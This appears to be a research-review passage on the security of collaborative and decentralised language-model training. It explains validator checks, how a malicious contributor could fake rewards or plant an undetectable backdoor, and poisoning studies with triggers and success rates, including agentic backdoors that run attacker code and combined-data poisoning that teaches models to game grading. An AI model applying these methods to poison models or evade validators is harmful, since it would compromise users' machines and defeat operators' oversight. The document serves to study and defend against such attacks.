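INTELLECT-2 guarded mainly against cheating for reward. Besides using TOPLOC to confirm that the right model had processed the text, its validators made several other checks:

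- An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with the model's stop token. The model had to give that token a probability above 10%, so contributors could not save work by cutting answers short.
- The probabilities of the chosen tokens had to look as though the full model had chosen them. This caught contributors who wrote the answer with a smaller model and used the large one only to pass TOPLOC.
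- A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined the questions, which stopped people from picking easy ones.
- Rewards and other reported numbers had to lie within fixed limits, and files had to have the right format.

To save time, the validators checked only a random sample of the submissions. If a file failed the check, the system penalised the contributor and removed them from the run. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

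A saboteur might have been able to get around the check on rewards. Contributors' machines ran the generated programs and reported the rewards, and none of the listed checks recalculates them. Someone could therefore have reported a full reward for a wrong answer without exceeding the limits, and the model would have learned to repeat the mistake. In the attacks that Blagoev and colleagues simulated, by contrast, malicious answers had to reach the correct result to earn the reward.

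INTELLECT-2 was better protected against the attack with long answers. Each question came with a target length, and an answer lost 0.0003 points for every token above or below it. A correct answer 2,000 tokens too long would earn 0.4 instead of 1. The researchers added this rule so that users could control how long the model thinks, and did not test it against an attacker. The model had not learned to follow the targets closely by the end of the run.

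The final scores are a poor measure of what outsiders contributed, because they mostly reflect the starting model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which already had extensive reinforcement learning, and its scores changed little. On one mathematics competition, the score rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while on a test of following instructions it fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The researchers attribute the fall to training only on mathematics and programming.

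Prime Intellect does report a false-positive rate for TOPLOC in SYNTHETIC-2, a later run in which contributors generated 4 million answers. The reported rate is 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. So few false alarms make it practical to punish offenders immediately. But the rate doesn't measure recall, which requires known cheats, such as fake submissions that the operator secretly sends from its own accounts.

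Covenant-72B's validator likewise rejected updates that looked copied or of poor quality. On average, 7.5 updates per round, or 31% of those submitted, did not go into the model. Some came from reserve participants who ranked too low, so the 31% does not measure cheating. Lidin and colleagues do not break the figure down by reason.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the organisations that built the systems, and some of those organisations depend on tokens or investors. They have more reason to publish benchmark scores than a list of successful attacks. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and repeat the benchmarks, but it would be much harder for outsiders to work out why the validator rejected particular updates. The absence of recorded sabotage could mean that nobody tried it, that the checks stopped it or that nobody noticed.

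### Who controls an open run

Open membership does not prevent one party from controlling a run. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators could score participants, but the one with the largest stake supplied the list of the top fifteen participants and the official copy of the model. A malicious operator of that validator could have favoured its own accounts.

A dispute in 2026 raised the same issue for the whole Bittensor network. Covenant AI left the network on April 9. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of it. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended the rewards for Covenant AI's projects and shut down some of their infrastructure. Steeves denied that he could suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending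 subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. If Dare is right, one person could have stopped a run without sending any bad updates. Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its decentralised training work elsewhere.

Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, rebuilt the project's part of the network under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* quotes his plan to train a model with a trillion parameters. TAO Times reported that another Bittensor project published a white paper in 2025 for IOTA, a framework for training language models collaboratively. Neither announcement is evidence that training with open membership is robust.

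### Teutonic-I and competition between whole models

Teutonic did complete a smaller run, from June 2 to August 10, 2026. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the published model, describes a competition instead of shared updates. Participants took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. The evaluator measured both models' loss on the same 2,048-token pieces of text. The challenger won if, with 99.9% confidence, its average loss was more than 0.0015 lower than the current best model's.

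Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 such duels. At most about two would have won by chance, without a real improvement of that size. The published model, the 191st winner, scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth as many parameters. But participants chose their own training data, and it is unclear from the page whether anyone checked that data for test questions. Some of the benchmark gain could therefore come from memorised answers.

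This design is efficient because the evaluator doesn't need to know how a participant trained, but it removes the protection that averaging provides. One participant in Covenant-72B supplied about 6% of a round's change, whereas a winner in Teutonic supplied every parameter of the new model. The cryptographic constructions for undetectable backdoors assume that the attacker has this kind of control, although not all of them apply to language models.

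An attacker would have to make a real improvement of 0.0015 and add a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. The evaluator would then have no reason to reject the model, and later participants would build on it. Their training might remove the backdoor, but the competition did not reward them for removing it. The published model had up to 190 predecessors, and the page documents no safety training that might have weakened a backdoor from any of them.

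## How the risks compare with centralised training

A company that trains a model on its own machines doesn't have to worry about Sybils or malicious updates. But it still depends on text that strangers wrote, on models and datasets from suppliers, and on employees who can change the parameters. Comparing centralised and collaborative training fairly therefore means considering how the same attacker could compromise each one.

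An attacker with a fixed budget who wants to plant a backdoor in a centrally trained model can publish poisoned text, compromise a supplier or recruit an employee. If a whitelisted group trains the model, the attacker can also break into a member's machines or try to become a member. If the run is open to anyone, the attacker only needs to register to take part.

### What each organiser can do

| Ability | Central operator | Whitelisted group | Open run |
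|---|---|---|---|
| See the training data | All of it, though there is too much to read | Often none, as with hospital scans | All of it if the organiser assigns public text, but not what participants add |
| Rerun a training step | Yes, with the same data, code and type of chip | Only if members disclose their data | Yes for assigned data, if the check allows for different hardware |
| Restrict access | Staff and suppliers, but not authors of web pages | Members as well | Mainly through entry costs |
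| Identify and exclude a culprit | An employee, through access logs; the author of a web page, often not | A member, permanently, unless secure aggregation hides individual updates | An account, whose owner may return under another name |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps copies | Yes, if someone keeps copies and participants accept the older version |

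The central operator is in the best position overall, but most of these abilities help only once someone suspects a problem. Restoring a checkpoint also requires knowing when the attack began. A central operator who discovers a backdoor's trigger can search the training text for it and look up when the model first trained on it. The organiser of an open run can look up a banned account's first contribution, but the same attacker may have used other accounts earlier.

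### Poisoned web text

Language models begin with pretraining, a long first phase of training on general text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can add to the web, so even a central operator trains on contributions from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that attackers can plant text on a large scale through public discussion pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text remains in the training data after the operator's filtering.

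An attacker may need very little text to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this did not protect them, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

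An attacker gains little from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then trained the models in three clean stages to become agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Its trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur in an ordinary request.

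| Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Average success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The middle column matters to an attacker who can wait for many users to trigger the backdoor, and the last column matters to a user who makes one request. Some requests were much more vulnerable than others. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 52% of requests had at least one success in 32 tries, but 97% would have if every try had succeeded independently 10.9% of the time.

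The poisoned models did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones, and the backdoor almost never appeared without its trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with 10.5% success in 32 tries on the largest model.

The 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs, so Souly and colleagues' figure does not apply to every kind of behaviour. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model still ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. Success rose with model size in the main experiments, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

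A whitelisted group or an open run that trains on the same web text takes on the same risk, however trustworthy its members are.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

An organiser might test each supplier's data separately, for example by training a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such a test can miss a backdoor that appears only when the poisoned data is combined with clean data.

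In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from such lists if a copy of the same model wrote them. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael in German, and none of the others.

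The same thing happened on a smaller scale with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of simple tasks after a prompt told it that passing was all that mattered. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up only a fifth of the training set, the figure was 15.7%.

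Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always occurs together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them the German goes with. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the trait that gets through is

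L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where

- nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples;
- q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1;
- a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. One of the two language models also learned the trait from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more of them, which the formula doesn't cover.

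The finding could be important for collaborative training because a validator who examined one participant's data in isolation might find it harmless, and the honest participants would then supply the clean examples that activate the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues did not test this. They fine-tuned small models on one combined dataset, and averaging updates from separate participants may work differently. A central operator can at least test a model trained on the complete mixture, but would see the effect only if the test included the trigger.

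### Insiders and suppliers

An employee of a central operator who has access to the parameters is a more powerful attacker than most participants in collaborative training. That employee might have enough control over the parameters or random numbers to plant the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting access, keeping logs and requiring two people to approve each change. It is hard to know how often insiders tamper with models, because companies have little reason to publicise cases.

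Attackers can also get in through suppliers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to malicious code running on users' machines. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has to trust whoever trained it, even if its own staff and machines are secure. Collaborative projects often start from another organisation's model too, as INTELLECT-2 did.

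### What a participant can do that the author of a web page cannot

An attacker who poisons web text has to do so before the operator collects it, and has little idea how the operator will use it. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the model's design nor how its later training will work. A participant in collaborative training knows much more and can have far more influence. In Covenant-72B, each participant whose update counted supplied about 6% of a round's change to the model. An outsider would have had to plant about 65 billion tokens on the web to supply the same share of the model's training text.

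A participant who controls their own software can also send arbitrary updates. For some simple models, poisoned data can lead training to the same result as false gradients. But Boudou and colleagues proved that when a third or more of the participants are malicious, arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can. In a simulation with 15 participants, arbitrary updates also did more damage when a smaller share of the participants was malicious.

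Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this advantage. These cryptographic proofs let a participant show that its update was computed from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A malicious participant could then only poison its data, so its power would be closer to that of someone who publishes a web page. The main obstacle, as with other cryptographic proofs of training, is the amount of computation required.

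A malicious participant who receives the current model in each round has a further advantage, because they can test whether a backdoor still works and strengthen it if it has faded. The German-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues weakened because nobody renewed it. Renewing a backdoor is risky, though, because each harmful update gives the validators another chance to catch it.

Finally, a participant may be able to hide its data. A central operator that learns of a trigger can delete every document containing it and train again, whereas a hospital network would have to rely on the malicious member to delete its own. Before the trigger is known, the central operator's advantage depends on its filters. Hu and colleagues think filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, but their results are mixed. In one series of runs with the rare trigger, the largest model's success in 32 tries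 fell from 20% to 0.8% when they used a tenth of the poison, as a filter that caught 90% would leave. Yet a smaller model, trained on less text with the same 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

### Removing the server

Some advocates of peer-to-peer training argue that it is more robust than federated learning because it has no central server that could fail. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, conclude that it can't be, because malicious participants gain several abilities when the server disappears:

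- They have more influence on their neighbours. If 100 participants send updates of limited size to a server, each has a weight of 1%. If a participant in a peer-to-peer network averages only four models, including its own, each has a weight of 25%.
- They can send different updates to different neighbours, while a server receives one update and passes the same result to everyone.
- They can single out one victim, because every participant has its own copy of the model.
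- They see their neighbours' individual updates, while a participant in federated learning normally sees only the combined result.

Suppose a participant training a one-parameter model averages its own value of 1.0 with 0.8 and 1.2 from two honest neighbours and one value from the attacker. The attacker wants the average to be 0, so it sends −3. Another participant's honest values are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the attacker sends it −2.4 to make that average 0 too.

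Limiting the size of each change slows this attack but may not stop it. Raynal and colleagues tested the attack against self-centred clipping, using eight honest participants and one attacker who knew everyone's updates. The participants trained a digit classifier, and each had four neighbours. With a fixed clipping limit, average accuracy fell from 87% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing. In a second attack, the attacker cancelled out everything one victim received from the others. The victim's accuracy fell to 9.2%, while the others still reached 49.4%.

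They also compared peer-to-peer training directly with federated learning. To give the attacker the same weight in both settings, they connected all nine participants to each other and used a plain average. The attacker sent back slightly noisy copies of what it had received. In the peer-to-peer network, it could send each participant a different copy, and accuracy fell below that of the federated model. This was a small test of one weak attack, but there is also a general argument that an attacker in a fully connected network is at least as powerful as one in federated learning. It can do whatever it could have done through a server by sending everyone the same update, and its additional abilities can only help it.

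Connecting a hundred participants directly to each other also takes 4,950 connections, compared with 100 to connect them all to a server. If participants have fewer connections, each attacker has more influence on its neighbours.

The conclusion assumes an honest server, because Raynal and colleagues consider only malicious participants. A malicious server could send any model to everyone, whereas a peer-to-peer network has no single point of control. Some designs without a trusted server also reduce the attacker's advantage. The published hashes in the system of Gorbunov and colleagues stop participants from adjusting their gradients in response to everyone else's, and the shared storage in Covenant-72B stopped an attacker from sending a different version to each participant.

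### The case for openness

Openness helps most against insiders and intruders. If an employee of a central operator secretly replaced the model's parameters, people outside the company might never find out. When many participants apply the same published updates to their own copies of the model, each can compare its copy with the official one and notice if the parameters have been replaced.

A public record of contributions would also let outsiders investigate a backdoor if someone found its trigger in the finished model. They could rebuild earlier versions, find the round in which the backdoor appeared and see which accounts contributed to it. Rebuilding a version takes little computation, because it only requires adding up the stored updates. But somebody has to store every update, and an account may not reveal its owner. A backdoor that developed gradually over many rounds might not be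 traceable to any one account.

Using several independent validators makes the checks harder to corrupt. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given validator. If a run has one validator, the attacker controls the checks 5% of the time. If five validators decide by majority, the attacker needs three of them, and the chance is about 0.1%. This holds only if the validators fail independently. A single attack could compromise all five if they run the same faulty software, and the advantage disappears if one validator makes the final decision, as in the first Gauntlet run.

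Openness also helps attackers, who can study the same records, rules and copies of the model as everyone else. The copies protect only against changes made outside the agreed procedure. If a malicious update passes the checks, every honest participant will add it to their own copy.

### Experiments that compare the settings directly

Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, come closest to a matched comparison. They trained the same digit classifier centrally, with a server and 50 participants, and in a peer-to-peer network of 50. They altered 90% of the training images of the digit 9 to look almost exactly like 4s, but kept the label 9. In one version, 45 participants held the altered images, and in the other, a single participant held them all. The table gives the F1 score for each of the two digits:

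| Training | Altered images | F1 for digit 4 | F1 for digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| Central | In the common dataset | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Federated | Spread over 45 participants | 0.666 | 0.790 |
| Peer-to-peer | Spread over 45 participants | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Federated | All with one participant | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| Peer-to-peer | All with one participant | 0.927 | 0.886 |

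Central training did better than both collaborative methods when the bad data was spread out, and worse when one participant held it all. Averaging limited the damage from that participant because it had only about 11% of the weight in the federated average, based on the size of its dataset, even though it held about 90% of the images labelled 9. Federated learning did slightly better than peer-to-peer training in both cases, which agrees with Raynal and colleagues.

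The experiment suggests that collaboration can limit the harm from one careless participant better than central training can, while a poisoned dataset that most participants use may do more harm. However, no participant was trying to do damage. Each ran the ordinary software and sent the update computed from its data, so the results provide little evidence about arbitrary updates or attackers who adapt to the defence. The experiment also tested only plain averaging and a small image classifier.

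No published experiment appears to test the same attacker against a central operator, a whitelisted group and an open run. The first Gauntlet run had a centrally trained model for comparison, but no known attacker. Simulated attacks usually fix the share of malicious participants in advance, which leaves out the main difference between whitelisted and open membership. A matched experiment would give the attacker one budget to spend on web text, stolen access or additional machines, and would need realistic prices for all three.
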